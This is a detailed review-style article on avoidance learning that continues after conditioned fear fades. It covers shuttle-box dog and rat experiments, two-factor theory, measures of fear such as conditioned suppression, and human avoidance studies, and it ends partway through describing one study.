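# Avoidance responding that continues after conditioned fear has faded

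## Avoidance learning and the two-factor theory

In avoidance learning, an animal or person learns to do something, or not to do it, because that prevents harm. Animals that have learned to avoid an electric shock often keep making the avoidance response long after the experimenter has switched off the shock and the animals' measurable fear of the signal that preceded it has declined.

Avoidance that continues after fear has faded has two common explanations, which people tend to confuse. One is that well-trained avoidance is a habit, meaning a response that a stimulus triggers regardless of the result's current value. The other is that it no longer depends on fear. A response can fit one explanation without the other. A driver may feel no fear and still fasten a seat belt to prevent injury, while a frightened animal may be acting out of habit. A related question arises about AI systems,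 since developers train them partly by giving some outputs lower scores, and the resulting behavior might also continue after the scoring stops. There is far less evidence on that question, and most of what psychologists know about avoidance comes from dogs, rats and human volunteers.

### One trial in a shuttle box

A shuttle box is a chamber with two compartments separated by a barrier or gate. The floor is a metal grid, and the experimenter can electrify either side. On a dog's first trial, a warning signal comes on, such as a light or a tone. This signal is called the conditioned stimulus (CS), and the dog has not yet learned that it precedes a shock. Ten seconds later, current runs through the floor, and the dog scrambles about until it gets over the barrier to the safe side. The signal and the shock both end at that moment. This first jump is an escape response, because it ends a shock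 that has already begun.

After several trials like this, the dog jumps sooner, during the ten seconds when only the signal is on. The signal then goes off and no shock comes. The movement is much the same as before, but it is now an avoidance response because it prevents the shock instead of ending it.

Jumping the barrier is active avoidance, in which the animal prevents harm by doing something. In passive avoidance it prevents harm by withholding an action. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, illustrated the difference with a rat in a six-foot runway. If the rat has five seconds after the gate opens to reach the far end before the floor is electrified, it usually learns to run in time. In the passive version, the experimenter first trains a hungry rat to run down the same alley for food, then removes the food and electrifies both the alley and the goal box. The rat soon stops running and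 stays in the start box. Success in either task means avoiding shock, but the active task requires a specific response, whatever the rat was doing when the danger began, while the passive task rules out a specific response and allows any behavior that keeps the rat out of the alley.

Extinction is the name of both a procedure and its usual effect. The procedure is to keep presenting the signal, or to keep allowing the response, with no further shock. The effect is the decline in responding that may follow. In avoidance learning, a dog that jumps on every trial gets no shock whether the apparatus is on or off, so it cannot find out that the shocks have stopped. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* makes the same point about Wistar-Kyoto rats, a strain that avoids almost perfectly once it has learned how.

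The same rats were responding less by the end of an extinction session, so they had sat through at least some signals that led to nothing. But on the first trial of the next session, they made the avoidance response again. Housing the rats in pairs, to make them less anxious, sped up the decline within a session but did not eliminate that first response. So the rats' ignorance of the change explains only part of the persistence in this strain.

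### The dogs of 1953

The classic data come from Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne (1953), in *Traumatic Avoidance Learning: Acquisition in Normal Dogs*. They trained 30 dogs in a shuttle box. As a warning signal, the lighting changed and the gate between the compartments was raised. Ten seconds later, the dog received an intense shock unless it had crossed. They trained each dog until it had avoided the shock on ten trials in a row.

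The dogs learned fast. The criterion required every dog to finish on a run of shock-free trials, so the absence of late shocks is less impressive than it sounds. The speed of the jumps is harder to explain by the criterion. Latency, the time from the start of the signal to the jump, kept falling after the last shock, and the dogs came to use only a small part of the ten seconds available.

Solomon, Leon Kamin and Wynne (1953), in *Traumatic Avoidance Learning: The Outcomes of Several Extinction Procedures with Dogs*, then tried to get rid of the response. The plainest method was to leave the shock off and carry on presenting the signal, and it failed. The dogs were still jumping when the shock apparatus had long been off for good, according to the account that Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidance learning*, give of the experiment. (They describe the signal as a buzzer, which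 does not match the light and gate of the acquisition study.)

Krypotos and colleagues count this among the first signs that avoidance can continue without fear. They reason that presenting a signal without shock normally reduces fear of it, so the dogs should have had little fear left while they kept jumping. This inference is uncertain because a dog that jumps almost at once also shuts the signal off almost at once, and we can't tell from the jumping alone whether such short exposures reduce fear. Most of the later dispute is about whether they do.

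The same team also tried response prevention, presenting the signal without shock while a glass barrier blocked the dogs' avoidance response. Wyrwicka (1980), in *Mechanisms of Motivation in Avoidance Behavior*, reports that the response extinguished with the barrier in place but not without it. The dogs may have learned about the glass but little about the signal. Blocking was more effective for Baum (1966), who kept animals on the grid floor for a few minutes with the shock off, after which avoidance extinguished rapidly. Prado-Alcala later found this method unreliable unless the experimenter combined it with electrical brain stimulation that produced a competing behavior.

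Solomon reported that trying to eliminate an avoidance response by punishing it with the same kind of shock that established it usually strengthens the response at first. The response may weaken after several punishments, but not always. Carlsmith (1961) trained some rats to run to avoid a shock and others to run to avoid a loud horn, then punished them for running during extinction. Rats punished with a different stimulus from the one used in training stopped running sooner than rats punished with the same one. Presumably, the animal takes a new shock as a sign that the original danger remains, so it runs as it learned to do in training.

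Avoidance can still extinguish. In experiments reviewed by Wyrwicka, it lasted longer when the shock was stronger and when the gap between signal and shock was shorter. With a weak shock and a long gap, avoidance stopped after several presentations of the signal alone, but with a strong shock a few seconds after the signal, it remained stable for months. The 1953 finding applies to dogs that received a very strong shock, which the papers' titles call "traumatic".

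### How the two-factor theory explains avoidance

Early researchers did not think avoidance needed a special theory. Vladimir Bekhterev's dogs flexed a leg at a cue that had come before a shock, and he considered this the same kind of reflex as salivation in Ivan Pavlov's dogs. Krypotos and colleagues give two reasons why this explanation is inadequate. First, salivation is a dog's automatic reaction to food, whereas the avoidance response is usually an ordinary voluntary movement chosen by the experimenter. Second, Pavlov's dogs got food whether or not they salivated, whereas in avoidance training the shock depends on what the animal does.

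This makes avoidance look like instrumental learning, in which the consequences of an action strengthen or weaken it. But when an avoidance response succeeds, nothing happens. The behaviorists who dominated psychology at the time believed that an event that had not occurred could not cause anything, so they had to explain what was strengthening the jump.

O. Hobart Mowrer's answer, which he published in 1947, became known as the two-factor theory. It runs in four steps.

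1. The animal experiences the warning signal and the shock together, and by Pavlovian conditioning the signal comes to evoke fear. This is the first factor.
2. Fear is unpleasant, so an animal that hears or sees the signal has a motive to act before any shock arrives.
3. The avoidance response ends the signal, or takes the animal away from it, and fear falls.
4. The fall in fear reinforces the response, making it more likely the next time the signal comes on. This is the second factor.

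According to Mowrer's two-factor theory, the dog jumps to escape the signal, and avoiding the shock is a by-product. The theory therefore explains the jump by the relief that immediately follows it, rather than by a shock that never occurs.

Neal Miller held a closely related view. He treated fear as a drive, like hunger, and thought that reducing it sustains avoidance. He and Mowrer disagreed about how animals learn the fear in the first place. Miller attributed all reinforcement to drive reduction, whereas Mowrer thought that animals learn fear simply because the signal and shock occur together. Krypotos and colleagues judge that Mowrer's version fitted the experimental data better.

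Some evidence favors the theory. Mowrer and Lamoreaux (1942) found that animals learned avoidance more readily when the response ended the signal as well as preventing the shock, as one would expect if ending the signal were the reward. Soltysik and Kowalska found that a sound that had accompanied shock made the heart speed up, while new neutral sounds had no significant effect. The heart slowed again as soon as the animal made the avoidance response and the sound stopped. If a fast heart is a fair sign of fear, this is roughly the rise and fall in fear that steps 1 and 3 require.

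The evidence is less favorable to step 3. Ehrman and Overmier, in *Dissimilarity of mechanisms for evocation of escape and avoidance responding in dogs*, trained one group of dogs to avoid shock and another to escape it, then presented a Pavlovian fear signal by itself. The avoidance-trained dogs made their response and the escape-trained dogs did not. If avoidance begins as an escape from a frightening cue, the escape-trained dogs should have made their well-practiced response too. Elzbieta Fonberg had found roughly the reverse, that dogs with an established avoidance response did not make it when she gave them the shock alone. Together, the two results suggest that a response is tied to the situation in which the animal learned it, and that fear or pain will not evoke it everywhere.

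In procedures that Murray Sidman introduced, shocks come at fixed intervals with no warning signal, and rats still learn to respond in time. Defenders of the theory replied that the passage of time can act as a signal, since a rat can come to fear the moment when a shock is nearly due. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, describes this reply and a second one. Critics had pointed out that the strength of avoidance does not match how afraid an animal looks, and defenders answered that fear is best understood as a central state or an expectancy, not as outward signs. But if no particular outward sign counts as fear, it is hard to say what observation would show that fear had gone.

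### What should happen when the shocks stop

If a dog never gets another shock, every later trial presents the signal with nothing after it, which is the extinction procedure for a Pavlovian reaction. Wyrwicka notes that a dog's conditioned leg flexion disappears within a few sessions once the shock to the leg stops, and conditioned salivation within several trials once the food stops. If fear behaves likewise, the signal should evoke a little less of it each time. The dog would then have less motive to jump and less relief to reward the jump, so the theory predicts that avoidance should fade after fear does.

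Suppose, for illustration, that each shock-free signal removes a tenth of whatever fear remains. After 20 trials the signal would evoke about 12 percent (0.9 to the power of 20) of the original fear, and the dog should be slow to jump. If the shock were still connected, the dog would eventually jump too late, get shocked, become frightened again and speed up, so runs of successful avoidance would be broken by occasional shocks. If the shock were off, the dog would jump later and later until it stopped jumping. Solomon and Wynne's dogs instead kept getting faster.

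Clinical evidence challenges a different part of the theory. Exposure therapy brings patients into contact with what they fear until the fear subsides. Two-factor theory implies that patients should not leave while still very afraid, because the relief would reinforce leaving. Krypotos and colleagues cite studies by Rachman and others in which patients improved about equally whether their fear was high or low when they ended the exposure. These findings bear more on whether relief acts as a reinforcer than on why avoidance persists, but step 4 relies on the same relief.

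### Anxiety conservation and partial irreversibility

Solomon and Wynne saw the difficulty in their own data but kept the theory, adding two principles to it in *Traumatic Avoidance Learning: The Principles of Anxiety Conservation and Partial Irreversibility* (1954).

Anxiety conservation explains the persistence of avoidance by the speed of the jumps. A fear reaction, including a racing heart, takes time to build, and a dog that jumps quickly switches the signal off before the reaction develops. Because the fear does not occur, it cannot extinguish, and the signal can still evoke it. The idea was also consistent with the dogs' showing fewer outward signs of emotion as they became practiced.

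Conservation works only if fear builds more slowly than the dog jumps, and if extinction requires the fear reaction to occur, so that a brief glimpse of the signal counts little or not at all. Both could be true. It is harder to explain what maintains the fast jumps. If the signal evokes no fear before the dog jumps, ending the signal cannot reduce fear, so according to step 4 nothing reinforces the response. One possible answer is that unrewarded jumps gradually slow down until one comes late enough for fear to arise. Relief then follows, and the next jumps are quick again. But each late trial is a real exposure to the signal without shock, so it should use up some of the reserve of fear. In the made-up example, if quick jumping cut the loss per trial from a tenth to a hundredth, the fall to 12 percent would take about 210 trials instead of 20. Conservation can delay extinction for a long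 time, but it does not by itself make avoidance permanent.

To explain the permanence of avoidance, Solomon and Wynne proposed that Pavlovian conditioning is partly irreversible, so that some fear of the signal remains however often the signal comes without shock. They relied on W. Horsley Gantt, who had found that his dogs' hearts still reacted to a conditioned signal months and even years after he had stopped using the shock.

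For remaining fear to explain the continued avoidance, three things would have to be true. The fear would have to be strong enough to send a dog over a barrier, but Gantt's observation concerns only the heart. The heart's reaction would have to measure fear rather than a separate bodily memory, which is far from obvious because the leg flexion in similar experiments disappears within a few sessions. The remaining fear would also have to survive real extinction, with long exposures to the signal.

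A small experiment by Kimmel, Kearns and Anderson, *Extinction instead of incubation following classical aversive conditioning in dogs*, is relevant to the last of these. They paired a tone once with a 12-milliampere shock in each of two dogs. The tone alone then raised the dogs' blood pressure, but this effect disappeared as the tone was repeated without shock. It returned four days later and disappeared again with more repetitions. Kimmel and colleagues were testing a different idea, Hans Eysenck's claim that fear can grow when the tone is repeated without shock. Two dogs given one shock each cannot refute that claim, which concerns severe and repeated shock. Still, the return of fear after a rest suggests that extinction does not erase the original learning. That is a weaker claim than the one Solomon and Wynne needed, which is that the fear itself persists.

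Wyrwicka considered leaving the signal on after the animal responds the most effective way to extinguish avoidance. Fonberg did this with dogs, continuing the signal through repeated jumps and ending it only when a dog had gone ten seconds without jumping. Avoidance extinguished fully in 46 trials over four sessions. The result seems to fit anxiety conservation, because the dogs could no longer cut the exposure short and their fear had time to occur and fade. But Wyrwicka argued that if such a small change in procedure can abolish the response, conservation and irreversibility are not enough to explain why it normally persists. In her view, the jump persists because it reliably makes the animal feel better by ending an unpleasant state that the signal still evokes. A trial without shock therefore strengthens the response, where one would expect it to weaken. On this account, when the signal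 stays on, the jump brings no improvement and the animal stops jumping, much as a rat stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food.

Fonberg's procedure cannot distinguish between these readings because it both lengthens exposure to the signal and removes the reward for jumping. Stefan Soltysik, who used the same method, thought that both processes occurred in turn. In his account, the continuing signal first suppresses the response, and the fear, no longer protected by the response, then extinguishes in the ordinary Pavlovian way. Jerzy Konorski proposed another version, in which the response prevents the animal from ever linking the signal with the relief that follows.

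All of these accounts explain the jumping by fear, though they differ over why the fear lasts. Under each of them, a well-trained dog would still be afraid of the signal if it had to stay and face it. Later theorists proposed instead that the dog jumps because it expects a shock if it stays and none if it jumps, which it could expect without being afraid. The jumping looks the same in either case, so deciding between the two explanations requires a measure of fear that does not depend on the jump.

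## Measured fear during shuttle-box avoidance training

Two-factor theory holds that a dog jumps when a light comes on because it fears the light. If jumping were the only evidence of that fear, the theory would predict nothing, because any result would fit it. A dog that kept jumping for years would be counted as afraid the whole time, and a dog that stopped would be counted as no longer afraid.

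Experimenters who measure fear separately from avoidance might find that an animal avoids without being afraid, or that it is afraid but doesn't avoid. Researchers have reported results close to each of these, and much of the later debate is about how closely the results match them.

### Ways of measuring fear

The most important measure of fear here is conditioned suppression, the drop in food-seeking while a feared signal is on. William Estes and B. F. Skinner reported it in 1941. Blackman's *Conditioned Suppression and the Effects of Classical Conditioning on Operant Behavior* describes their experiment. They let rats press a lever for occasional food until the pressing was steady, then played a three-minute tone that ended in an unavoidable shock. After repeated pairings, the rats pressed at about a third of their usual rate during the tone.

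Lever pressing has nothing to do with avoiding the shock, so an experimenter can train an animal to avoid in one box and test its fear of the signal in another. The usual score is the suppression ratio:

suppression ratio = B / (A + B)

A is the rate of pressing just before the signal, and B is the rate while the signal is on. If a rat presses 24 times in the minute before a one-minute tone and 6 times during it, the ratio is 6 / (24 + 6), or 0.20. A rat that stops pressing during the tone scores 0, and one that keeps pressing at the same rate scores 0.5.

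| Presses before (A) | Presses during (B) | B / (A + B) | B / A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 24 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 24 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last column gives a simpler ratio that some laboratories use instead. Blackman warns that using both ratios can cause confusion. A score of 0.5 means no suppression on the first scale but a halving of the response rate on the simpler one. The first scale is also uneven. A rat that presses half as often as usual scores 0.33, which is two-thirds of the way from complete suppression to none.

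Suppression can be a sensitive measure of fear. In an experiment by Robert Rescorla (1968), shocks came only during a tone, and their probability differed between groups of rats. The median suppression ratio was about 0.20 when the probability was 0.1, about 0.10 when it was 0.2, and 0 when it was 0.4. But 0 is the lowest possible ratio, so a rat that has already stopped pressing cannot show that it has become more afraid. Its fear could also presumably fall some way before it started to press again.

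The ratio also depends on the food. Stein, Sidman and Brady (1958) varied how much of each session the signal took up. Their rats suppressed only as far as they could without losing more than about a tenth of the available food. Lyon (1964) found that pigeons suppressed more when food came less often. The ratio therefore reflects how fear competes with feeding, and two groups' ratios are comparable only if the animals are working for food under similar conditions.

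Suppression may also fail to reveal weak fear. Annau (1960) compared five strengths of shock and found that the weakest produced no suppression. That shock may have caused no fear, or too little to interrupt a meal. Rats given the second-weakest shock, 0.49 milliamperes, suppressed their pressing heavily and then partly returned to their normal rate. So a decline in suppression need not mean that the animal has unlearned the connection between signal and shock. It may have grown used to a mild shock, or learned to eat in spite of it.

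Freezing, in which the animal holds still except for breathing, is a more direct sign of fear, and an observer can time it. But a rat cannot freeze and run at the same time. In *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance*, Oleson and Cheer (2013) gave rats two seconds of light in which to press a lever to prevent a series of shocks. The rats went straight to the lever on successful trials but first hesitated and seemed to freeze on failed ones. If successful avoidance partly consists of not freezing, then freezing measured during avoidance is not independent of the avoidance response.

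Heart rate is also an unreliable measure of fear, because jumping a barrier makes the heart beat faster whether or not the dog is afraid, and a frightened animal that is holding still may have a slower heart rate than usual. Stress hormones are less tied to particular movements, and Coover, Ursin and Levine (1973) found that rats had less corticosterone in their blood once they were good at avoiding than early in training. But corticosterone takes minutes to build up, so a blood sample reflects the whole session, including the handling and the box, and cannot isolate a few seconds of fear at the start of each signal.

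### Fear after 1, 3, 9 and 27 avoidances

Solomon and Wynne judged fear by eye, rating how emotional each dog looked. The ratings were lower after the dogs had reached the training criterion, though several dogs stayed agitated. According to Oleson and Cheer, Solomon remarked in the companion paper on extinction that the animals "learn to relax" in the presence of the signal.

These ratings are suggestive, but a dog that jumps within a second or two of the signal gives an observer little time to see whether it is frightened. A dog resting between trials may be calm because it knows it can deal with the next signal. The average also hides a lot of variation. Some dogs stayed agitated, and they kept avoiding too, so an observer could not tell from the jump alone whether a dog was calm or agitated.

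Leon Kamin, who had worked on the dog experiments, looked for a better measure of fear. He, C. J. Brimer and A. H. Black used conditioned suppression in *Conditioned Suppression as a Monitor of Fear of the CS* (1963).

1. The experimenters trained rats to press a lever for food.
2. They moved the rats to a shuttle box and trained them to avoid shock when a sound came on. Separate groups stopped training after 1, 3, 9 or 27 avoidances.
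3. They returned the rats to the lever and played the sound from time to time while the animals worked for food.

The four amounts of training were runs of consecutive avoidances, although Oleson and Cheer describe them as numbers of trials. A rat in the last group had to avoid the shock 27 times in a row. It had usually failed and been shocked before it managed this, so it had been through many more than 27 trials.

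The sound suppressed pressing less in the rats that had avoided 27 times in a row than in the rats with less training. The rats that performed best at avoidance were therefore the least afraid of the signal. The sound still slowed their pressing, so they had not lost all fear of it.

A strength of the design is that step 3 took place in a different box with no barrier to cross, so the well-trained rats could not have been calmer simply because they had a way out. However, the rats had never been shocked in that box, and fear learned in one place often weakens in another. The test may therefore have underestimated how afraid they would have been of the sound in the shuttle box. This would apply to every group, so it does not explain the difference between them unless longer training had also taught the rats that the sound was dangerous only in the shuttle box.

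A simpler explanation of the decline is Pavlovian extinction, since rats that made 27 consecutive avoidances also heard 27 consecutive signals without shock, compared with 9 for rats that made 9. In that case, the decline would not be specific to avoidance. Starr and Mineka (1977), in *Determinants of Fear over the Course of Avoidance Learning*, tested this by pairing each learner with a yoked rat that received the same signals and shocks at the same times but could not control them. The learners' fear declined with extended training, but their partners' fear did not, although both had heard the same number of signals without shock.

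Starr and Mineka then gave some partners an extra cue when the learner responded. These rats also became less afraid, even though they still had no control. The drop in fear seems to have depended on some event signaling that the danger had passed. A rat that crosses the barrier gets this signal from its own movement and the change of surroundings, while a yoked rat without the extra cue gets no signal as clear.

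Mineka and Gino (1980), in *Dissociation Between Conditioned Emotional Response and Extended Avoidance Performance*, again found less fear after extended training, with no matching loss in the strength of the avoidance response. "Conditioned emotional response" is another name for conditioned suppression. If fear drives avoidance, avoidance should eventually weaken as fear falls. Kamin's rats had stopped training at 27, so their avoidance might have been about to decline, but Mineka and Gino's result makes that less plausible.

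Fear does not decline under every procedure, though. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (2024), rats avoided shock by stepping onto a platform when a tone sounded. In two of the three experiments, freezing increased from the first day of training to the second. In the remaining experiment, freezing did not increase, but the rats that could avoid shock froze more than yoked rats that could not. Starr and Mineka's results would suggest the opposite.

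I would not give the conflict too much weight, because two days is early in training, when fear might still be growing. A rat on a platform can also freeze there until the tone ends, so freezing and avoidance compete much less than they do in a shuttle box. The experiments do show that rats don't always become calm as soon as they have learned what to do.

### Animals that stop avoiding while still afraid

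So far the awkward cases have been animals that avoid well with less fear than expected. Mineka and Gino had already described the reverse in 1979, in *Dissociative Effects of Different Types and Amounts of Nonreinforced CS Exposure on Avoidance Extinction and the CER*. They exposed rats to the warning signal without shock until the rats stopped making the avoidance response, but the signal still suppressed feeding when they tested the rats with food. The type of exposure that best ended avoidance was not correspondingly effective against fear.

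The end of avoidance does not necessarily show that the fear has gone. For example, the dogs that stopped jumping when Solomon's glass barrier blocked them may still have been afraid of the signal, since a frightened animal with no working response may well stay where it is.

Two-factor theory can accommodate these results if fear energizes whichever response is strongest. An animal that has practiced crouching behind a barrier might then crouch out of fear, just as it used to jump out of fear. But we could no longer predict what the animal will do just from knowing that it is afraid. The theory would need to explain how one response replaces another, and the rise and fall of fear does not explain this.

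### Whether a little fear is enough

Dorothy and Wallace McAllister, the best-known defenders of a fear-based explanation, did not dispute that fear declines. In *Fear Theory and Aversively Motivated Behavior* (1991), they argued that critics had overestimated how much fear the theory requires. Krypotos and colleagues present Mowrer's theory as the view that high levels of fear motivate avoidance, and Kamin's rats are evidence against that version. In the McAllisters' account, a well-learned response needs only a little fear to set it off, and the animal fears the box as well as the signal.

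The part about well-learned responses has a natural form in Clark Hull's theory of behavior, which multiplies the learned strength of a response by the drive behind it:

tendency to respond = learned strength × fear

In an invented example, a rat early in training might have a learned strength of 0.3 and a fear of 0.8, which multiply to give a response tendency of 0.24. After long training, the strength has risen to 0.9 and the fear has halved to 0.4, so the tendency is 0.36. The rat is now more likely to respond even though it is half as afraid. The same arithmetic could account for Kamin's result and for Solomon and Wynne's dogs, which kept getting faster while they looked calmer.

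The formula's one firm prediction is that if fear is 0, the tendency is 0, however well the animal has learned the response. The shuttle-box results above neither contradict this nor give it much support, because some fear remained in all of them. A fair test would have to eliminate fear, or compare equally practiced animals with different amounts of fear to see whether the more fearful ones respond more readily.

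It is reasonable to suspect that fear of the apparatus motivates avoidance, since rats learn to fear places where they have been shocked. Kamin's test in the lever box could not detect that fear because the animals were no longer in that place. But this fear explains avoidance much better in some boxes than in others. Where one side is always dangerous and the other always safe, an animal that crosses leaves the frightening side, and its fear can fall. In a two-way shuttle box like the one Solomon and Wynne used, the dog has been shocked on both sides, so it jumps from one place it has reason to fear into another.

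In a two-way box, fear of the apparatus might make the dog restless, but crossing does little to relieve that fear. It is also present between trials, when the well-trained dog mostly stands still. The defense therefore still depends on fear of the signal, which declined, to explain why the dog jumps when the signal comes on rather than at other times, and what rewards the jump.

Defenders of the McAllisters' proposal also risk returning to the circular argument at the start of this section. If they claim that any trace of fear is enough to sustain avoidance, even one too small for any instrument to detect, then the only evidence for that fear is that the animal is still avoiding. The proposal is worth testing only with a limit on how small the remaining fear can be, or an independent way of detecting it.

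Oleson and Cheer take the opposite view. They suggest that in a well-trained animal the warning signal comes to represent successful avoidance, and that fear may become irrelevant. They recorded dopamine release in a part of the rat's brain involved in motivation. It rose at the warning light when the rat went on to avoid the shock, and fell when the rat failed to. It also fell at a tone that had preceded inescapable shock. So on successful trials the warning light did not affect dopamine the way a frightening signal did.

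This is consistent with their suggestion but falls short of establishing it. Their claim is about overtrained animals, but they began recording when the rats were avoiding on only about half of trials. For evidence on overtrained animals, they rely on Solomon's relaxed dogs and Kamin's experiment, both of which show a decline in fear. A decline in fear does not by itself show that fear has stopped motivating the avoidance, and the McAllisters reject that inference.

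### People who could press a button

With human participants, experimenters can measure fear several times within a trial and also ask about it. Franke, Melzig and Benke (2024), in *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training as a potential mechanism*, did this with 24 healthy young adults. Colored shapes appeared on a screen for about 17 seconds. One signaled a coming shock to the left arm, one signaled a shock to the right arm, and one was safe. The shocks were unpleasant but not painful.

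Eight seconds after a shape appeared, its frame turned red for one second, and pressing a button with the correct hand could then cancel the shock. The experimenters did not tell participants that the press worked only 80 percent of the time. The shape stayed on the screen after the press, and any shock came near the end. Each shape appeared 30 times, and participants pressed on 99 percent of the trials with a danger shape.

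Franke and colleagues mainly measured the startle reflex. People blink at a sudden burst of noise, and they blink harder when they are afraid. The researchers played one burst before the chance to press and another several seconds after it. They also recorded skin conductance, which rises with sweating but reflects general arousal as well as fear.

Before the press, the danger shapes strengthened the blink on the first trial of avoidance training but not reliably after that. The difference in skin conductance between danger and safe shapes lasted longer, but it was also gone after about ten presentations of each shape. After the press, both measures were higher for the danger shapes throughout training. At the end, people still rated the danger shapes as more frightening and more likely to bring a shock than the safe one, although both ratings had fallen.

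I don't think the title's "persistent defensive reactivity" is evidence that fear fails to fade with practice. One correct press in five failed, so a participant who had just pressed was waiting to find out whether a real shock was coming. This was fear of a danger that was still present, and it has little bearing on a dog whose shock generator has been off for weeks. The finding is more useful as a warning that the timing of measurement matters. Fear would have appeared to fade almost at once if measured only before the press, and hardly at all if measured only afterwards.

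The low readings before the press are closer to the original puzzle, since people kept pressing almost every time when their blink showed no sign of fear. However, the early noise came about ten seconds before any shock, so people may have learned that nothing happens that soon. During the initial training, without a button, the danger shapes had strengthened the blink at both points, but each shape had appeared only twice. Without a group that saw the shapes 30 times and had no button, we can't tell how much of the early calm came from being able to act. The experimenters had also told the participants what the button did, which gave them good reason to press whether or not they felt afraid.

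Franke and colleagues found no sign of relief after the press, and they count this against theories in which relief maintains avoidance. The finding is some evidence against those theories for the everyday safety behaviors they had in mind, such as speaking quietly at a party to escape notice. It is weaker evidence against Mowrer's theory, in which fear falls because the response ends the signal, since in this experiment the signal stayed on and the response sometimes failed. Franke and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have been looking forward to a good outcome, which some studies have found strengthens the blink too.

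### Reduced, unmeasured and absent fear

A low fear reading can easily mislead. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (2015), volunteers learned to press a button to avoid a shock, and over eight trials the difference in their skin conductance between the danger signal and the safe one shrank. It grew again on the first trial after the experimenters took the button away.

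The signal had not become more dangerous in the meantime. The volunteers had been calmer because they could do something about it, though they still knew what it meant. If Solomon and Wynne's dogs were like this, they looked relaxed because they were confident that jumping would work, and they might have been terrified if someone had closed the gate. An experimenter who tests only while the response is available will miss this fear.

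The lower fear in Kamin's rats is harder to explain by a way out, because they had no barrier to cross when they heard the sound in the lever box. Their fear therefore seems to have been truly reduced, though some of it may not have carried over from the shuttle box. Reduced fear is a problem for the view that avoidance should rise and fall with fear, but it doesn't show whether avoidance would continue if the rest of the fear disappeared.

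The absence of fear is the hardest to demonstrate. The experimenter would have to present the signal in the original box, with the response blocked, and find that the animal behaves as it does toward a signal that has never preceded shock. A suppression ratio near 0.5 would not be enough, because Annau's weakest shock produced no suppression either. Several measures that agree would help, as would showing that each can detect mild fear in other animals under the same conditions. The experimenter would then have to unblock the response and see whether the animal still made it.

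## Avoidance that returns after fear has been extinguished

In most of the experiments described so far, fear declined while the avoidance response still worked, so the animals may have been calm only because they could avoid the threat. A stricter test is to extinguish the fear first, with the response blocked, and then make the response available again. If the animal still avoids, its avoidance does not depend on the extinguished fear.

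Early studies of response prevention came close to showing that avoidance can return after fear has been extinguished. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, Bram Vervliet and Ellen Indekeu note that rats in those studies stopped avoiding sooner if the experimenter had first blocked the response. But the early researchers reported only how many trials the rats took to stop, not how often the rats avoided when the response first became possible again. The rats never stopped immediately, so avoidance had presumably returned for a while.

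### Rats with a removable platform

In *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum*, Bravo-Rivera, Roman-Ortiz and colleagues (2015) measured the return of avoidance directly. They trained hungry rats to press a bar for sucrose pellets, then introduced a 30-second tone that ended with a two-second shock through the floor. A small platform in the corner opposite the bar protected a rat from the shock, but the rat could not reach the bar from there. A pellet became available about every 30 seconds, so a rat that spent a whole tone on the platform gave up roughly one pellet.

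Training lasted ten days, with nine tones a day. One group then heard 15 tones a day without shock for two days, with the platform still in place. For the other group, the experimenters removed the platform and repeated the 15 tones daily until the tone suppressed each rat's bar pressing by less than 25 percent at the start of a session. This took three to five days. The experimenters excluded two of the 24 rats in this group because they never met the criterion. A day after its last extinction session, each group heard two test tones without shock, with the platform available.

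| | Platform left in during extinction | Platform removed during extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Rats tested | 23 | 22 |
| Time spent freezing at test | 26.0% | 6.9% |
| Time spent on platform at test | 24.2% | 23.6% |
| Rats on platform more than 40% of the time | 7 (30%) | 6 (27%) |

Six of 22 rats avoided again after their fear had met the criterion for extinction. The two groups had practiced avoidance equally but differed greatly in how much they froze. Hull's formula, in which fear multiplied by learned strength determines avoidance, therefore predicts less avoidance in the less fearful group, but that group avoided no less than the other.

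However, the groups differed in more than fear. Rats with the platform in place could learn that staying off it was safe. According to Bravo-Rivera and colleagues, rats typically test the floor for shock with their front paws during the tone, and this group's time on the platform fell from 66 percent of the tone to 10 percent on the first day of extinction. The rats without a platform had no chance to learn this, yet most of them hardly used it when it came back. Extinguishing their fear probably did end avoidance in the majority, so the challenge to fear theory comes from the minority that still used the platform.

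Even in that minority, the fear may not have gone completely. Bravo-Rivera and colleagues calculated suppression as the difference between the pressing rates before and during the tone, divided by their sum. A rat that pressed at 60 percent of its usual rate during the tone would score 25 percent, so a rat could meet the criterion while the tone still noticeably interfered with its feeding. The group's average on the last day of extinction was 24 percent.

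The test was also short, with one minute of tone in total. The platform covered about a quarter of the floor, so a rat wandering at random would have spent about as much time on it as the average rat in either group. An untrained rat would probably have spent less, since the food was in the opposite corner, but all 47 rats had learned to avoid, so there was no untrained group. The averages are therefore weak evidence that avoidance persisted, and the six rats that spent much longer on the platform are better evidence.

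### People with a free button

Vervliet and Indekeu ran two experiments with 20 volunteers in each. The volunteers saw a picture of a desk lamp that turned blue before an uncomfortable shock and yellow when no shock would follow. The experimenters told the volunteers in advance what the colors meant and showed each color twice. They then added a red button to the screen for the next eight trials of each color, and clicking it canceled the shock.

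In the first experiment, the researchers then removed the button and the shocks for 8 or 12 trials of each color. Fear returned when the button disappeared, then declined over these trials, as measured by the volunteers' ratings of danger and their skin conductance. When the button came back for four trials of each color, still without shock, the volunteers clicked it again, less than in training but still more for the blue lamp than for the yellow one.

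In the second experiment, the button stayed on the screen during extinction, but people were asked not to click it, and nobody did. When the experimenters lifted the ban, clicking returned, as it had in the first experiment, but it was further below its training level. People seem to have learned something from leaving a visible button alone and getting no shock that they could not learn while the button was missing.

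Fear had not gone completely in either experiment. Over the last four extinction trials, danger ratings and skin conductance were both still higher for the blue lamp, and the difference was no smaller in people who had 12 trials than in those who had 8. Vervliet and Indekeu acknowledge that this leftover fear may have caused the clicking to return.

Wake, van Reekum and Dodd (2021), in *The Effect of Social Anxiety on the Acquisition and Extinction*, extended the extinction phase to 16 trials for each signal. Their 80 participants, all women, saw two faces, one safe and the other sometimes followed by a shock and a voice shouting "Get lost". The women had no way to avoid during extinction, but afterwards they could again press the space bar to do so.

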